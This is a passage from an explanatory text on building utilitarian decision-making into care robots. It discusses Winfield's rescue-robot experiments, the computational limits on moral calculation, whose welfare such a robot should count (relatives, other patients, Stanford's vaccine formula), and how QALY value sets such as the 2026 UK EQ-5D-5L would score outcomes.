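| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall into the hole |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | They collide at low speed |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The human falls into the hole |

Because A puts the human's safety before its own, it goes ahead and right and drives into her path.

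The experiment had about 30 moves to score, so the designers replaced these hand-set numbers with a formula. The formula drew A towards its goal and, when the simulation showed that H was in danger, more strongly towards H. The pull towards H was not strictly necessary, but it made A react much faster. It also meant that the designers had built in part of the rescue, because A favoured approaching a robot in danger before comparing the results of doing so.

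When A was alone, it avoided the hole every time. When it tried to rescue a single robot, H, it always succeeded because their near-collision triggered H's obstacle avoidance and turned H away. When two robots were heading for the hole, A saved neither in 14 of 33 runs, although it had time to save one.

Winfield (2014), in *On internal models part 2 ethical robot*, uses the videos to explain these failures. Robot A started towards one robot, detected that the other was in danger, turned towards that one, and lost too much time. The team deliberately left out a rule for choosing between the two robots, partly because they thought ethicists should write it.

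Act utilitarianism already allows A to save either robot, because both choices give the same total and both are better than saving neither. A failed because it predicted its own behaviour wrongly. Each simulation assumed that A would continue its move for ten seconds, but A chose again half a second later and could turn round. A Markov decision process avoids this mistake by including the robot's later choices in its predictions. A simpler repair is to pick one robot at random and stick with it, as a robot does in a passage from Isaac Asimov's *The Robots of Dawn* that a reader posted under Winfield's account. Without such a repair, a care robot could keep turning back and forth between two residents who have both called for help.

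The success with one endangered robot depended on conditions that a care home may not offer. A's simulator projected H's path as a straight line at constant speed. H wobbled a little, but A corrected for this by checking H's position every half second as it approached. A robot that brings someone a sleeping pill cannot correct its prediction this way, because the person has already swallowed the pill by the time the robot can observe the effects. H was also much more predictable than a person, because its program only made it drive straight ahead and avoid obstacles. The experimenters had also put the hole into A's simulator beforehand, and they acknowledge that A could not respond to changes in its environment.

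### Systems for the home and for shared robots

In *Application of soar cognitive agent based on utilitarian ethics theory*, Van Dang, Tran and colleagues (2017) applied utilitarian ethics to home service robots using Soar, a software architecture for reasoning agents. In *Application of modified Asimov's laws to the agent of home service robot*, Van Dang, Jun and colleagues (2018) used Soar to apply a modified version of Asimov's laws to a robot that delivers food to elderly and ill people.

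In *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) class the 2017 system as consequentialist and as a case of optimisation, which means that a fixed formula gives each action a value and the robot takes the action with the highest value. They list no evaluation of the system. Their survey covers 48 machines, and over half of the papers offer no evaluation or only an informal one, such as a few example scenarios. They count nine of the papers as consequentialist, including those on JEREMY, Utilibot and the robots with the hole.

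Tolmeijer and colleagues attribute part of the problem to a lack of benchmarks and of agreement on the correct output. This is a better reason for not testing a robot's final choice than for not testing its predictions. People who disagree about whom a robot should help can still agree on whether a resident fell, and compare the outcome with the robot's predicted probability of a fall.

A more recent system has undergone more testing but makes a different kind of judgement. *A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots* (2026) deals with a robot that is helping one person when another asks for its help. In its main example, Alice has a small child with her and urgently needs a bathroom, while Bob, who is elderly, wants to go to a pharmacy. Both have rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they think various groups should get priority.

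| Who should get precedence | Alice's rank | Bob's rank |
|---|---|---|
| People with a small child | 4 | 5 |
| People in urgency | 3 | 3 |
| Elderly people | 2 | 4 |

The robot negotiates for both Alice and Bob. It begins with Bob's claim that he is elderly, which is worth 2 by Alice's ranks. Her own claims are worth 4 + 3 = 7, so the robot rejects Bob's request on her behalf. It then checks one of Alice's claims, the small child, against Bob's profile. By his ranks, that claim is worth 5 and his own is worth 4, so the robot accepts on his behalf and stays with Alice. If neither side accepts, the robot uses a default such as first come, first served.

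The test used ten fictional users, who formed 45 pairs. Each member of a pair interrupted the other once, which made 90 cases. The robot's choice matched the expected one in all 90. Decisions took about 1 to 1.6 seconds, including roughly 1 second to load the second user's data, even when each profile ranked 100 considerations. All the testing ran in software, some of it with a simulated robot.

The perfect score shows that the program follows its rules, because the researchers worked out the expected answers from the same profiles. The robot never predicts what will happen to Alice or Bob, so the score can't show whether anyone is better off. Urgency is either true or false, so a child who needs a bathroom and a man whose pharmacy closes in two minutes get the same points for it. The framework is fast partly because it adds up ranks instead of simulating consequences. Its designers suggest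 that a later version could let each task's progress and effort influence the choice, but only slightly.

### Problems that grow too fast

Computational complexity is the study of how much time or memory a problem needs as it gets larger. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if the time needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of its size, such as its square. If the time doubles with every added item, the problem is intractable, and even a very fast computer soon takes too long to solve it.

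*On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) begins with a robot that has an oracle, an imaginary device that instantly gives the value of any action's outcome. Choosing the best single action is then easy, because doubling the number of actions only about doubles the time needed. JEREMY's loop solves this kind of problem, with its user supplying the values instead of an oracle. The problem is still tractable for plans of up to two actions, but it becomes difficult when a plan can contain any number of actions.

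A robot on a night shift might bring a resident a sleeping pill, walk her to the bathroom and fetch her a blanket. The order of these tasks matters, because walking her to the bathroom is more dangerous after the pill than before it. The robot therefore can't just score each task separately and do all those with a positive score. If any combination of tasks could have such an effect, the robot can be sure of the best plan only by checking every plan. The last column of the table shows how long this would take at 60 plans a second, the rate at which Winfield's robot simulated moves.

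| Tasks available | Selections, ignoring order | Plans, counting order | Time to check every plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 64 | 1 second |
| 10 | 1,023 | 9,864,100 | 46 hours |
| 15 | 32,767 | About 3.6 trillion | About 1,900 years |

A computer a thousand times faster would still need almost two years for the 15 tasks.

Without the oracle, the robot also has to make the predictions. Exact prediction with an unrestricted Bayesian network is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would also solve a huge class of other problems quickly. Nobody has found a fast method for those problems, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Stenseke reports that approximating the answer is also NP-hard if the method has to work for every possible network.

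Planning has similar limits. The number of states in a Markov decision process doubles with every yes-or-no fact the robot tracks, so 20 facts about a resident and her room give over a million states. The second version of Utilibot would also allow for faulty sensors, which makes the problem harder because the robot has to plan with the probability of each state instead of a known state. This kind of planning is intractable in general for a fixed number of steps. With no limit on the number of steps it is undecidable, which means that no algorithm can solve every case.

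### What approximation buys

Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible and that developers should aim for the best that limited resources allow. The same analysis finds intractable problems in following general rules and in learning virtues from examples, so the finding doesn't count against utilitarianism alone. It also concerns the worst case, whereas a robot choosing between four tasks can check every plan, and a small network for one resident may produce an answer in moments.

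For larger problems, designers can make prediction fast by restricting the network to a simple chain, in which each variable depends only on the one before. But the chain may leave out real causes. A resident's risk of falling depends on her medicine, her eyesight, the floor and the time of night, and a chain cannot represent all of these acting together.

Another restriction makes approximate prediction tractable by excluding extreme probabilities, such as those near zero. This is a serious problem for a care robot because many of the worst outcomes, such as a fatal allergic reaction, are very unlikely. Ignoring a one-in-10,000 chance of losing 100,000 points overstates an action's expected utility by 10, which is enough to reverse many of the choices in the earlier examples.

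Sampling has a similar weakness. Utilibot would update its networks with a particle filter, which keeps a limited number of samples, each a possible version of the situation, and estimates an event's probability from the share of samples in which it happens. The method is fast, and more samples make it more accurate. But with 1,000 samples drawn at random, the chance that none contains a one-in-10,000 event is about 90 per cent, so the robot would usually treat the event as impossible. Designers can have the robot check specifically for disasters they have thought of.

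The robot can also consider fewer moves and look less far ahead. Winfield's robot considered 30 moves and looked ten seconds ahead, which was enough for a robot heading towards a hole. For the sleeping pill, a ten-second forecast would show only that the resident had swallowed it, because the benefit and the danger come later.

For some problems, even guaranteeing a good approximation is intractable. Stenseke describes a kindergarten with more children than babysitters, where an unattended child may get into mischief and the staff lose track of what that child is doing. The mathematical version is called the restless bandit problem. A care robot with several residents faces a very similar problem, because the others' conditions change while it is with one of them, and it learns about these changes only by checking on them. Finding the best schedule is intractable, and so is finding one guaranteed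 to be close to the best in every case. Guaranteed approximations exist for a looser version, in which the robot attends to an average of one resident at a time but may sometimes attend to several at once.

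## Deciding whose welfare enters the sum

A robot can only predict what will happen to people in its model, but act utilitarianism also counts people the robot will never observe. The theory doesn't provide a way to find them, so someone has to list the people to include.

### Following one call through a hospital

In the ward example, the robot left Mr B to call the nurse for Ms A because calling scored 0.3 and staying scored 0.2. That table covered three people, but the call affects more. The nurse was bringing Mrs C her tablets, so Mrs C has to wait. If Mr B falls while he is alone, his daughter may have to take a week off work to look after him. Ms A's son, who phones from abroad, is relieved to hear that his mother's pain has eased. If the robots call so often that the hospital has to hire another nurse, her salary comes out of a budget that could have paid for other patients' treatment.

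| Affected people | What the robot could observe | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| The patient beside it | Movement, voice, vital signs | Pain she hides, and what she would prefer |
| Other patients who wait | Call bells, and the nurse's task list if the hospital shares it | How bad the wait is for each of them |
| Staff | Where the nurse is and how many calls she has answered | Tiredness, a sore back, worry about her job |
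| Family carers | Visits and phone calls | Lost sleep, lost earnings, anxiety at home |
| People who lose care elsewhere | The price of what the robot uses | Who they are and what they lose |

Staff can gain or lose from a robot. Londoño, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots*, asked 298 caregivers in the United States, Mexico and Chile about robots that deliver supplies, help patients into bed, monitor vital signs or assist with walking. The caregivers expected less work and less risk, but they worried about unreliable machines, the need for human oversight and the loss of jobs. These opinions, collected in an online survey, show which effects to look for but not how large they are.

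### When a missing person changes the choice

Suppose Mr B's daughter would be somewhat pleased if the robot stayed with him, but this is not very likely because she may never hear about it. On JEREMY's scale she gains 1 × 0.2 = 0.2 if the robot stays and nothing if it leaves. Counting her raises the total for staying to 0.4, above the 0.3 for calling, although nothing has changed for Ms A, Mr B or the nurse.

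In general, leaving people out changes the choice when their total utility under the second-best action exceeds their total under the best action by more than the best action's margin among the people counted. The daughter's difference is 0.2 and the margin is 0.1, so leaving her out changes the choice. Someone who would gain the same amount from both actions has a difference of zero, so the designer can safely leave her out. If there are more than two actions, the designer has to compare the best one with each of the others, because the third-best could also overtake it.

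A designer can use this condition without knowing who is missing. One person's score in JEREMY runs from −1.6 to 1.6, so leaving one person out can shift the comparison by at most 3.2. If the margin is above 3.2, including any one missing person would not change the choice. But a table with three rows cannot produce a margin above 9.6, so four missing people could in principle overturn any choice based on it.

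Adding some of the missing people can also make the choice worse. Suppose Ms A's son would gain 0.2 from the call, and Mrs C's delay is somewhat displeasurable and somewhat likely, which scores −1 × 0.5 = −0.5. The table adds people to the list one step at a time.

| People on the list | Call the nurse | Stay with Mr B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mr B only | −0.5 | 1.0 | Stay |
| Mr B and Ms A | 1.1 | 0.2 | Call |
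| The nurse as well | 0.3 | 0.2 | Call |
| Mr B's daughter as well | 0.3 | 0.4 | Stay |
| Ms A's son as well | 0.5 | 0.4 | Call |
| Mrs C as well | 0.0 | 0.4 | Stay |

If the two relatives were the only people missing, the robot would choose correctly with neither of them on its list but wrongly with only the daughter added. It could easily include only the daughter, because a robot is more likely to know about a relative who visits than one who phones. The choice changes so often here because the margins are small. If Ms A were choking, calling would win by too much for any of these additions to change the result, provided the scale allowed for the difference between discomfort and death.

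### How much illness affects relatives

The daughter's 0.2 is invented, but researchers have measured how much illness affects families. In *Measuring Health Spillovers for Economic Evaluation*, Al-Janabi, Van Exel and colleagues (2015) surveyed 1,587 relatives of 1,218 people in the UK who had survived meningitis, on average 12 years earlier. They scored everyone's health with the EQ-5D, a questionnaire about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression, on a scale where 0 is death and 1 is full health.

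Relatives of survivors with lasting after-effects, such as learning disabilities or balance problems, scored 0.041 lower than relatives of survivors without any. Forty per cent of them reported anxiety or depression, compared with 23 per cent of the others. The survivors with after-effects scored 0.19 lower than those without, so each close relative lost about a fifth as much health as the patient. The gap between the two groups of relatives was about the same however long ago the infection had been, so Al-Janabi and colleagues suggest treating it as a loss of 0.041 QALYs per relative per year.

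They also estimated how relatives' health varied with the survivor's. On average, a relative's score changed by 16 per cent of the change in the survivor's score. In families where two people replied, the figure was 18 per cent for the closest relative and 11 per cent for the second closest. A treatment that gives a patient one QALY might therefore give these two relatives another 0.29 between them. Extending the pattern to more distant relatives raises the total to between 0.33 and 0.48.

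Because relatives rated the survivor's health as well as their own, a gloomy parent might have scored both too low. Al-Janabi and colleagues checked this by substituting the second relative's rating of the survivor, and the result barely changed. The families came from a charity's membership list, and only 37 per cent of the households replied. The researchers also expect their figures to be somewhat high because many of the survivors were children with psychological problems. The figures are associations, so they may partly reflect the relative's influence on the survivor.

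Counting relatives' gains can change which patient comes first, because families differ. If every patient's family gained 29 per cent of what the patient gained, the robot would multiply all patients' gains by 1.29 and the ranking would stay the same. But a resident who gains 10 and has two close relatives would count for 12.9, and would get the robot before a resident without a family who gains 12. Al-Janabi and colleagues see the same problem in health budgets, where counting relatives could draw money away from illnesses that affect only the patient. They suggest reporting relatives' benefits separately as well as in the total, which works for a committee but not for a robot that has to act on a single number.

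### Predicting one carer's health

A robot might try to use what it knows about Mr B to estimate the daughter's welfare. Al-Janabi, Manca and Coast (2017), in *Predicting carer health effects for use in economic evaluation*, tested this idea on 497 pairs of carers and patients from the meningitis survey, measuring their health again after a year. They built four statistical models on half the pairs and tested them on the other half. The models predicted the change in each carer's health, mostly from the patient's health, symptoms and use of healthcare.

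In the half of the sample used to build the models, the correlations between predicted and actual changes were 0.38 to 0.50. In the other half, they were only 0.02 to 0.03, so the predictions were almost useless for individual carers. Adding the carer's age, sex and living arrangements did not help. The models were better at predicting averages for groups of carers, with errors between 0.002 and 0.020, but some of the changes were just as small. Among carers in the second half whose patients' after-effects had stayed the same, health fell by an average of 0.008, while the model predicted a fall of 0.028.

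Al-Janabi, Manca and Coast recommend collecting data from carers instead of predicting it. To do this, the robot would have to ask the daughter how she is. It could do so once a month, but not while Ms A is waiting for the nurse.

The designer also has to decide how many relatives to include, and any limit is a judgement, even a limit of one. According to *Modelling Informal Carers' Health-Related Quality of Life*, many economic evaluations count only one carer per patient, although care at the end of life affects an average of eight people. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the National Health Service (NHS) in England on which treatments to fund, considered an analysis of a drug for spinal muscular atrophy that included two or three carers. Patient experts had told its committee that the disease also affected grandparents, siblings and family friends.

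### People who lose care elsewhere

In a health system with a fixed budget, money spent on a robot is not available for other care, and economists call the benefit lost elsewhere the opportunity cost. The people who lose that benefit are usually impossible to identify, but Claxton and colleagues estimated in 2015 how much NHS spending it takes, at the margin, to produce one QALY. If the figure is £13,000, other patients lose one QALY for every £13,000 diverted from their care to robots.

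*Health Opportunity Costs* describes the method Claxton and colleagues used. At the time, 152 local bodies called primary care trusts bought healthcare for their areas, and they spent different amounts. The researchers first estimated how a change in a trust's total spending would be divided among 23 groups of diseases, and then how spending on each group changed the number of deaths from those diseases. Areas with sicker people tend to spend more, which can make spending look harmful. The researchers therefore adjusted for need and used instrumental variables, a technique that isolates differences in spending that do not result from how ill people are.

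They could detect an effect on deaths in only 11 of the 23 groups. In most of the others, such as mental health, care mainly improves people's quality of life, which death rates don't measure. They estimated about £13,000 per QALY, a figure that *Modelling the cost-effectiveness of pay-for-performance in primary care in the UK* uses alongside NICE's range of £20,000 to £30,000. *Country-Level Cost-Effectiveness Thresholds* points out that the customary range had not come from an assessment of what other patients lose.

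Suppose a hospital spends £130,000 on a robot that gains its patients 8 QALYs. If spending the money on other people's care would have gained one QALY per £20,000, they would have gained 6.5 QALYs, so the robot looks worthwhile. At £13,000 per QALY, they would have gained 10, so buying the robot reduces total health by 2 QALYs. A study that followed only the robot's patients would measure a gain of 8 QALYs in both cases.

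The £13,000 figure is uncertain. *The cost-per-QALY threshold in England* explains that Claxton and colleagues had to assume how long the benefits last, because their model covered a single year and treatment in one year can keep someone alive for many more. They also had to assume how healthy a person would be after spending had prevented her death. If such people soon die of something else, each QALY costs more than if they live as long as anyone else. Critics also disagree about the direction of the error, and *Caveat emptor NICE* considers the true figure "probably lower" than £13,000.

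*Estimating health system opportunity costs* notes that studies of these costs estimate an average relationship between spending and health. The average may not fit a particular hospital, which could pay for its robot by cutting something wasteful or by closing a stroke unit. Even so, a rough estimate of the health lost is better than leaving it out, which treats the loss as zero.

The robot should not include its own purchase price when it chooses between calling the nurse and staying. The hospital has already spent the money, so the loss to other people is the same whichever action the robot takes. The price matters when the hospital decides whether to buy the robot. When choosing an action, the robot needs to count only losses that differ between its options, such as the use of the nurse's time or an ambulance.

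### Stanford's vaccine formula

Institutions also leave people out. In December 2020, Stanford Medicine used a formula to rank its employees for the 5,000 doses in its first round of COVID-19 vaccinations. Only seven of its more than 1,300 residents (doctors in training) were included in that round, although many residents regularly treated COVID-19 patients.

The AI Incident Database records that Stanford's vaccine formula gave each employee up to 3.48 points based on age, job, and state health guidelines. Government Technology's *Stanford Vaccine Algorithm Left Frontline Workers at Back of Line* adds that people aged 65 and over or 25 and under received points for age. Jobs and departments received points for how common COVID-19 was, the percentage of tests that were positive, and the percentage of tests collected.

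The formula did not measure how much contact each person had with infected patients. Residents move between units, so they had no assigned location. According to Palo Alto Online's *Stanford's resident doctors largely cut out of first COVID-19 vaccinations* (2020), residents said that this gave them zero points, and most were also the wrong age to gain many. Stanford did not explain the calculation publicly, so this account of the missing location comes from the residents. If it is correct, the formula treated people whose exposure was unknown as if they had none.

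Adding points for age to points for exposure is also a poor way to estimate benefit. A person's risk of dying from COVID-19 is the chance that she catches it multiplied by the chance that it kills her if she does. Someone who meets nobody has almost no risk at any age, but an additive score still gives her all her age points. Ross and Brodwin (2020), in *3 lessons learned from issues with Stanford's vaccine distribution algorithm*, give the example of a 68-year-old senior doctor who normally works in the hospital but now sees patients remotely. Her age and usual job suggest a high risk, but she has almost no contact with infected patients.

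Stanford's chief medical officer, Niraj Sehgal, defended the variables as similar to those used at other hospitals. He said that young staff would rank lower under a formula designed to protect people likely to become severely ill than under one designed to protect those who treat COVID-19 patients. That choice may explain why some residents ranked below older doctors on the same wards, but not why staff working from home ranked above those residents, since people with little exposure are unlikely to die of COVID-19 caught at work.

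A utilitarian would also count the people a vaccinated employee protects. A medical resident who catches the virus may infect patients and cannot treat anyone while she is ill. The University of California's hospital in San Francisco took some of this into account. A group of doctors, administrators and ethics experts put everyone who worked in COVID-19 units or the emergency room, including cleaners, in the same priority group. At least some of them got their first appointments by lottery, so the hospital did not have to score each person's risk.

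The Stanford fault came to light because the people it had left out noticed it. On Thursday, 17 December, the chief residents wrote to Stanford's leaders, saying the leaders had known about the error since Tuesday and had decided not to correct it. Sehgal said the lists were drafts for review that had been published as final. Residents protested the next morning, and the leaders apologised that day, as NHPR's *Stanford Apologizes After Vaccine Allocation Leaves Out Nearly All Medical Residents* (2020) reported. Department heads then named the people at highest risk, and by Monday night more than 600 residents and fellows had received the vaccine, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm, allocates more vaccines to front-line residents* (2020).

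The head of paediatrics told her department that the formula had placed most residents within the first 10,000 doses. The leaders had not realised that almost no residents were in the first 5,000. A trial run with the real staff list and number of doses would have shown this. Andrew Beam, a Harvard epidemiologist, told Ross and Brodwin that Stanford could have emailed staff a draft of the tool and asked them to enter their job, age and level of training.

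The residents could read the list, compare notes and organise a protest. A care home resident with dementia who waits ten minutes longer every night because of a robot's formula can do none of this, and the robot may never produce a list for her family to check.

### When patient, family and professionals disagree

A robot that serves one person at home still affects several people, and they may disagree about what it should do. Jenkins and Draper (2015), in *Care, Monitoring, and Companionship*, discussed such conflicts with 123 older people, relatives and professional carers in 21 focus groups in Britain, France and the Netherlands. In one invented case, Louis, who is 75, uses his robot to play poker online. He falls regularly and does not let the robot tell his family. After one fall he could not get up for some time and developed a bladder infection, and his daughters-in-law had to look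 after him. The family wants to reprogram the robot to report his falls and stop letting him play poker.

Professional carers usually supported Louis's right to gamble as long as he had the mental capacity to decide. Some suspected that the family was protecting its inheritance. Some of the older people were more sympathetic to the family, because the children would have to deal with any debts. Some participants in each of the three kinds of group thought the effects on carers could justify reporting the falls.

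The participants came largely from user panels set up for a robotics project, and the researchers wrote the cases to provoke disagreement, so the study cannot show how common these views are. But it does show that the patient's and carers' interests need separate entries in the sum, because a robot that counts "helping the family" as part of helping Louis would hide the conflict between them in a single score.

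Act utilitarianism counts the daughters-in-law's lost time and worry as much as it would count the same losses to Louis. It would also count their lost inheritance and the gains of the people who beat Louis at poker. But counting relatives' welfare does not give them control over the robot. If they could enter Louis's scores as well as their own, they could get any result they wanted. Jenkins and Draper conclude that carers can sometimes limit an older person's autonomy in the short term to protect it in the longer term. The utilitarian sum could support this if an unreported fall would put Louis in a nursing home, but someone with nothing to gain from the estimate needs to judge the chance of such a fall honestly.

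### Where to draw the boundary

A designer could limit the list to the robot's own patient, include everyone present, or try to cover the whole health system.

A robot that counts only its own patient's welfare needs the least data, and the data concern the person it can observe best. This causes problems when several robots share a nurse. Mr B's robot would stay with him (1.0 against −0.5), while a robot that served Ms A would call the nurse (1.6 against −0.8). If ten patients each had such a robot, each robot would call whenever its own patient stood to gain anything, and the nurse would have to decide which calls to ignore.

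Counting only the people present is convenient, because the robot can detect them with its sensors. But it is hard to defend, since Mrs C's wait is just as unpleasant when she is down the corridor. It would also favour patients whose relatives visit often over those whose relatives live abroad.

Counting everyone in the whole system matches the utilitarian standard, but the robot would have to guess at the welfare of many of them. It would also lead to choices that many people would reject. Ramanayake, Wicke and Nallur (2021), in *Immune Moral Models*, asked people to choose between giving a vaccine to someone at high risk, as the rules required, and giving it to a celebrity who might persuade many others to get vaccinated. They found that people's willingness to break the rule was related to what others stood to gain, but neither utilitarianism nor rule-based ethics fully explained the answers.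 A care robot that counted everyone in the system would face similar choices whenever one patient's recovery mattered to more people than another's.

Alternatively, the robot could serve only its patient while the institution decides how to share nurses, beds and money. A utilitarian can accept this if the robot's estimates for everyone else would be poor. The hospital can still account for other people's welfare by setting a penalty for each use of a shared resource. In the example of the thump in the night, each alert lowered another resident's welfare by 5 points. If the hospital has every robot subtract 5 points per alert, a robot that estimates only its own patient's welfare will call at the same 13 per cent threshold as one that includes the other resident. The hospital can raise the penalty on busy nights.

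This division also makes someone answerable for the allocation. Kaiser Permanente, another Californian health system, never considered using an algorithm to allocate its vaccines. Its head of COVID-19 response told the San Francisco Chronicle that the decision needed clinical experts and could not be delegated. But experts can still draw up a poor list. Parker, Persad and Peek (2022), in *Errors in Converting Principles to Protocols*, argue that the committee advising the US government on vaccines gave priority to too broad a group of health workers, which broke its own principle of maximising benefits.

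A fixed penalty would also be wrong on some nights. Five points may be fair on average for interrupting the nurse, but it is too low when she is resuscitating someone, so the robot would need to know when she must not be disturbed. The institution cannot set a penalty for every emergency in advance, either. In the house fire that Pirni and colleagues imagine, a robot that strictly served its owner would leave an unconscious guest behind even if it had time to save both. A robot in a private home therefore needs at least one exception, for serious danger to anyone it can observe. A delivery robot shared by thirty residents has no single patient to serve, so its list has to include everyone waiting for it.

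## Choosing a scale for welfare

The robot needs a welfare score for everyone on its list in each outcome. JEREMY's user picks one of five descriptions of pleasure, and Utilibot's designer took scores from vital signs. Health economists are more systematic and ask members of the public how much life they would give up to avoid a health problem. A hospital that wants a utilitarian robot might well start with the resulting scale, because health services already use it to decide which treatments to fund.

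### From a questionnaire to a number

The usual starting point in England is the EQ-5D, the five-heading questionnaire that the families of meningitis survivors filled in. In the five-level version, EuroQol's *Health Questionnaire* (2009), people tick the box under each heading that best describes their "health TODAY". The mobility boxes range from no problems in walking about, through slight, moderate and severe problems, to being unable to walk about.

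Economists write the answers as five digits. A person in state 11111 has no problems, and a person in state 21143 has slight problems walking, severe pain and moderate anxiety. Five headings with five boxes each give 5⁵ = 3,125 possible states.

The digits describe a health state but don't show how bad it is. Measuring how bad it is requires a value set, which NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) defines as a mathematical model that converts the answers into a utility, where 1 is perfect health and 0 is being dead. Each country needs its own value set because people in different cultures rate the same health states differently.

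### Trading years and taking gambles

The values come from interviews. In a time trade-off, the interviewer asks a woman whether she would prefer to live for ten years with severe hip pain and then die, or to live for nine years in full health and then die. The interviewer changes the number of healthy years until she finds the two lives equally good. Suppose this happens at seven years. If a year in full health has a utility of 1 and a year with the pain has a utility of u, then 10 × u = 7 × 1, so u = 0.7.

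This doesn't work for a state so bad that she would rather die at once than spend ten years in it. For such states, Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues (2023), in *UK Valuation of EQ-5D-5L, a Generic Measure of Health-Related Quality of Life*, planned to add ten healthy years before the ten bad ones. The woman compares this twenty-year life with a shorter one in full health. If she finds six healthy years equally good, then 10 + 10 × u = 6, so u = −0.4. The lowest possible score is −1, for a state that she would give up all ten healthy years to avoid.

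The standard gamble uses risk instead of time. The interviewer offers the woman with hip pain an imaginary treatment that will either cure her or kill her immediately, and changes the chance of a cure until she has no preference between taking it and living with the pain. If that chance is 80 per cent, the utility of living with the pain is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8.

The same woman can honestly give both answers. If she hates gambling with her life, she will accept only a small risk of death, which raises her score in the gamble. If she cares less about years in the distant future, she will give up more of them to escape the pain, which lowers her score in the time trade-off. Each score therefore reflects both how bad the pain is and her attitude to risk or time.

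The difference matters for a robot that maximises expected utility. A score of 0.7 implies that a cure is worth trying at any risk of death below 30 per cent, but this woman would refuse any risk above 20 per cent. The standard gamble is better for such choices because it directly measures the risk a person would accept. It would also have revealed the problem with Utilibot's score for a high fever. But the current UK value set is based only on time trade-offs.

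### How 102 states became 3,125

Rowen, Mukuria and Nathan's *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L* (2026) reports 1,200 interviews with a representative sample of UK adults, nearly all by video. The interviews took place in 2023 and each person valued ten health states, according to *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L*, a summary from ISPOR, a society of health economists.

Between them, the participants valued 102 states, about 3 per cent of the total, and a statistical model estimated the rest. Under the protocol, the states were chosen to suit an additive model, in which each problem subtracts a set amount whatever the person's other problems are. Severe pain therefore lowers the score by the same amount for someone who can walk and someone who can't. Rowen and colleagues defend this by saying they know of no evidence that interactions between problems matter, and that testing them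 all would require an unmanageable number of states.

These questions are hard to answer well. An earlier value set for England, published in 2018, drew criticism because many answers were easy values such as 1, 0.5 and 0, and some people gave worse states higher scores than better ones. Its developers disputed some of the criticism, but NICE declined to use it. In the new study, participants saw the ranking their answers implied and could mark any answers they would reconsider. The researchers then left those answers out.

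### QALYs and the price of one

A QALY calculation multiplies the years a person spends in each health state by the utility of that state. Suppose a man would live five more years at a utility of 0.6 without a treatment, for a total of 3 QALYs, and six more years at 0.8 with it, for a total of 4.8. The treatment gains him 1.8 QALYs. If it costs an extra £45,000, each QALY gained costs £25,000.

NICE compares this figure with a range, which for years was £20,000 to £30,000. After a government decision, it now uses £25,000 to £35,000 for new and ongoing appraisals. NICE expects the change to add three to five medicines or new uses of medicines a year to the 70 or so it already recommends. Marshall (2026), in *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say*, reports an industry estimate of how many patients could benefit.

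The range is a spending policy, so a purchase whose cost per QALY falls below it can still reduce total health, as the £130,000 hospital robot could at £16,250 per QALY. The government raised the range partly to support the life sciences industry. That is a reasonable aim for a government, but it should not affect a robot's estimate of a patient's welfare.

NICE doesn't treat all QALYs alike either. It multiplies the QALYs gained by 1.2 or 1.7 for some severe conditions, and it can pay £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY for ultra-rare diseases. How to measure a QALY and whether one is worth the same to everyone are separate questions.

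### What the new value set changes

Until 2026, NICE used values from the 1990s for an older version of the EQ-5D with three levels per heading. Researchers who used the five-level version had to convert their results to the old scale. *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* (Lamb, 2026), a commentary for the pharmaceutical industry's trade body, reports that on 27 August NICE confirmed the switch to the new values. In its April consultation, NICE had proposed using them only for evaluations that start after the change, without reopening old decisions just to apply them.

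Biz, Hernández Alava and Wailoo (2026), in *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England*, compare the two value sets:

| | Old, three levels | New, five levels |
|---|---|---|
| Possible states | 243 | 3,125 |
| Worst score | −0.594 | −0.567 |
| Average score across states | 0.137 | 0.322 |
| Median score across states | 0.109 | 0.336 |

The ends of the scale are almost the same, but most states in between now score higher and lie closer together, which can reverse a choice. Suppose a hospital can either relieve one patient's symptoms for a year or give another patient, who has the same symptoms, an extra year of life with them. In invented numbers, a year with the symptoms scores 0.3 on the old scale and a year of relief scores 0.75, so relief gains 0.45 and the extra year gains 0.3. If the new scores are 0.55 and 0.8, relief gains 0.25 and the extra year gains 0.55. The priority switches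 from the first patient to the second, although neither patient's condition has changed.

Biz and colleagues found this pattern when they recalculated 39 of NICE's past decisions. For 17 decisions on cancer treatments, which mostly extend life, the cost per QALY fell by an average of 11 per cent. For 11 decisions on non-cancer treatments that improved quality of life without extending life, the cost per QALY rose by an average of 61 per cent.

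Most care robots belong with the second group, since fetching, lifting and keeping people company seldom extend people's lives. *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set*, from the health economics research organisation OHE, notes that anxiety, depression and usual activities now count for relatively more, and mobility and self-care for relatively less. A robot that eases loneliness might therefore lose less from the change than one that helps people wash.

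A designer who mixes the two scales could do worse than one who sticks to either. *Transition-Level Utility Implications of the 2026 UK EQ-5D-5L Value Set*, by Mumford, Candlish and colleagues, compares the new values with those from the old conversion method for all 3,125 health states. It examines every case in which one answer gets worse by one level and the others stay the same. The two methods' estimates of the loss differed by 0.052 on average. In 11 per cent of cases, the old conversion raised the score although the person's health had become worse, which the new value set never did.

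### One errand at night

Suppose a robot enters a bedroom in the dark and terrifies a resident with dementia for twenty minutes. Assume the fright takes her from full health to the worst state on the UK scale, a drop of 1.567. A year has 525,600 minutes, so she loses 1.567 × 20 / 525,600, or about 0.00006 QALYs. At £25,000 per QALY, preventing her terror would be worth about £1.50.

The interviews provide no evidence for this particular figure, though a utilitarian can accept that a short harm usually counts for less than a long one. The people who supplied the scores imagined spending ten years in a state, and nobody asked them about twenty minutes. Ten years is more than 260,000 times as long, and dividing their answers by 260,000 assumes that a state's badness is strictly proportional to the time spent in it. But sudden terror may be worse per minute than a constant anxiety that a person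 has learned to live with.

The questionnaire might also not record the fright at all. If the resident fills it in the next afternoon and ticks "slightly anxious", as she does every day, her score stays the same. By this measure, going in with the light on is as good as going in with it off.

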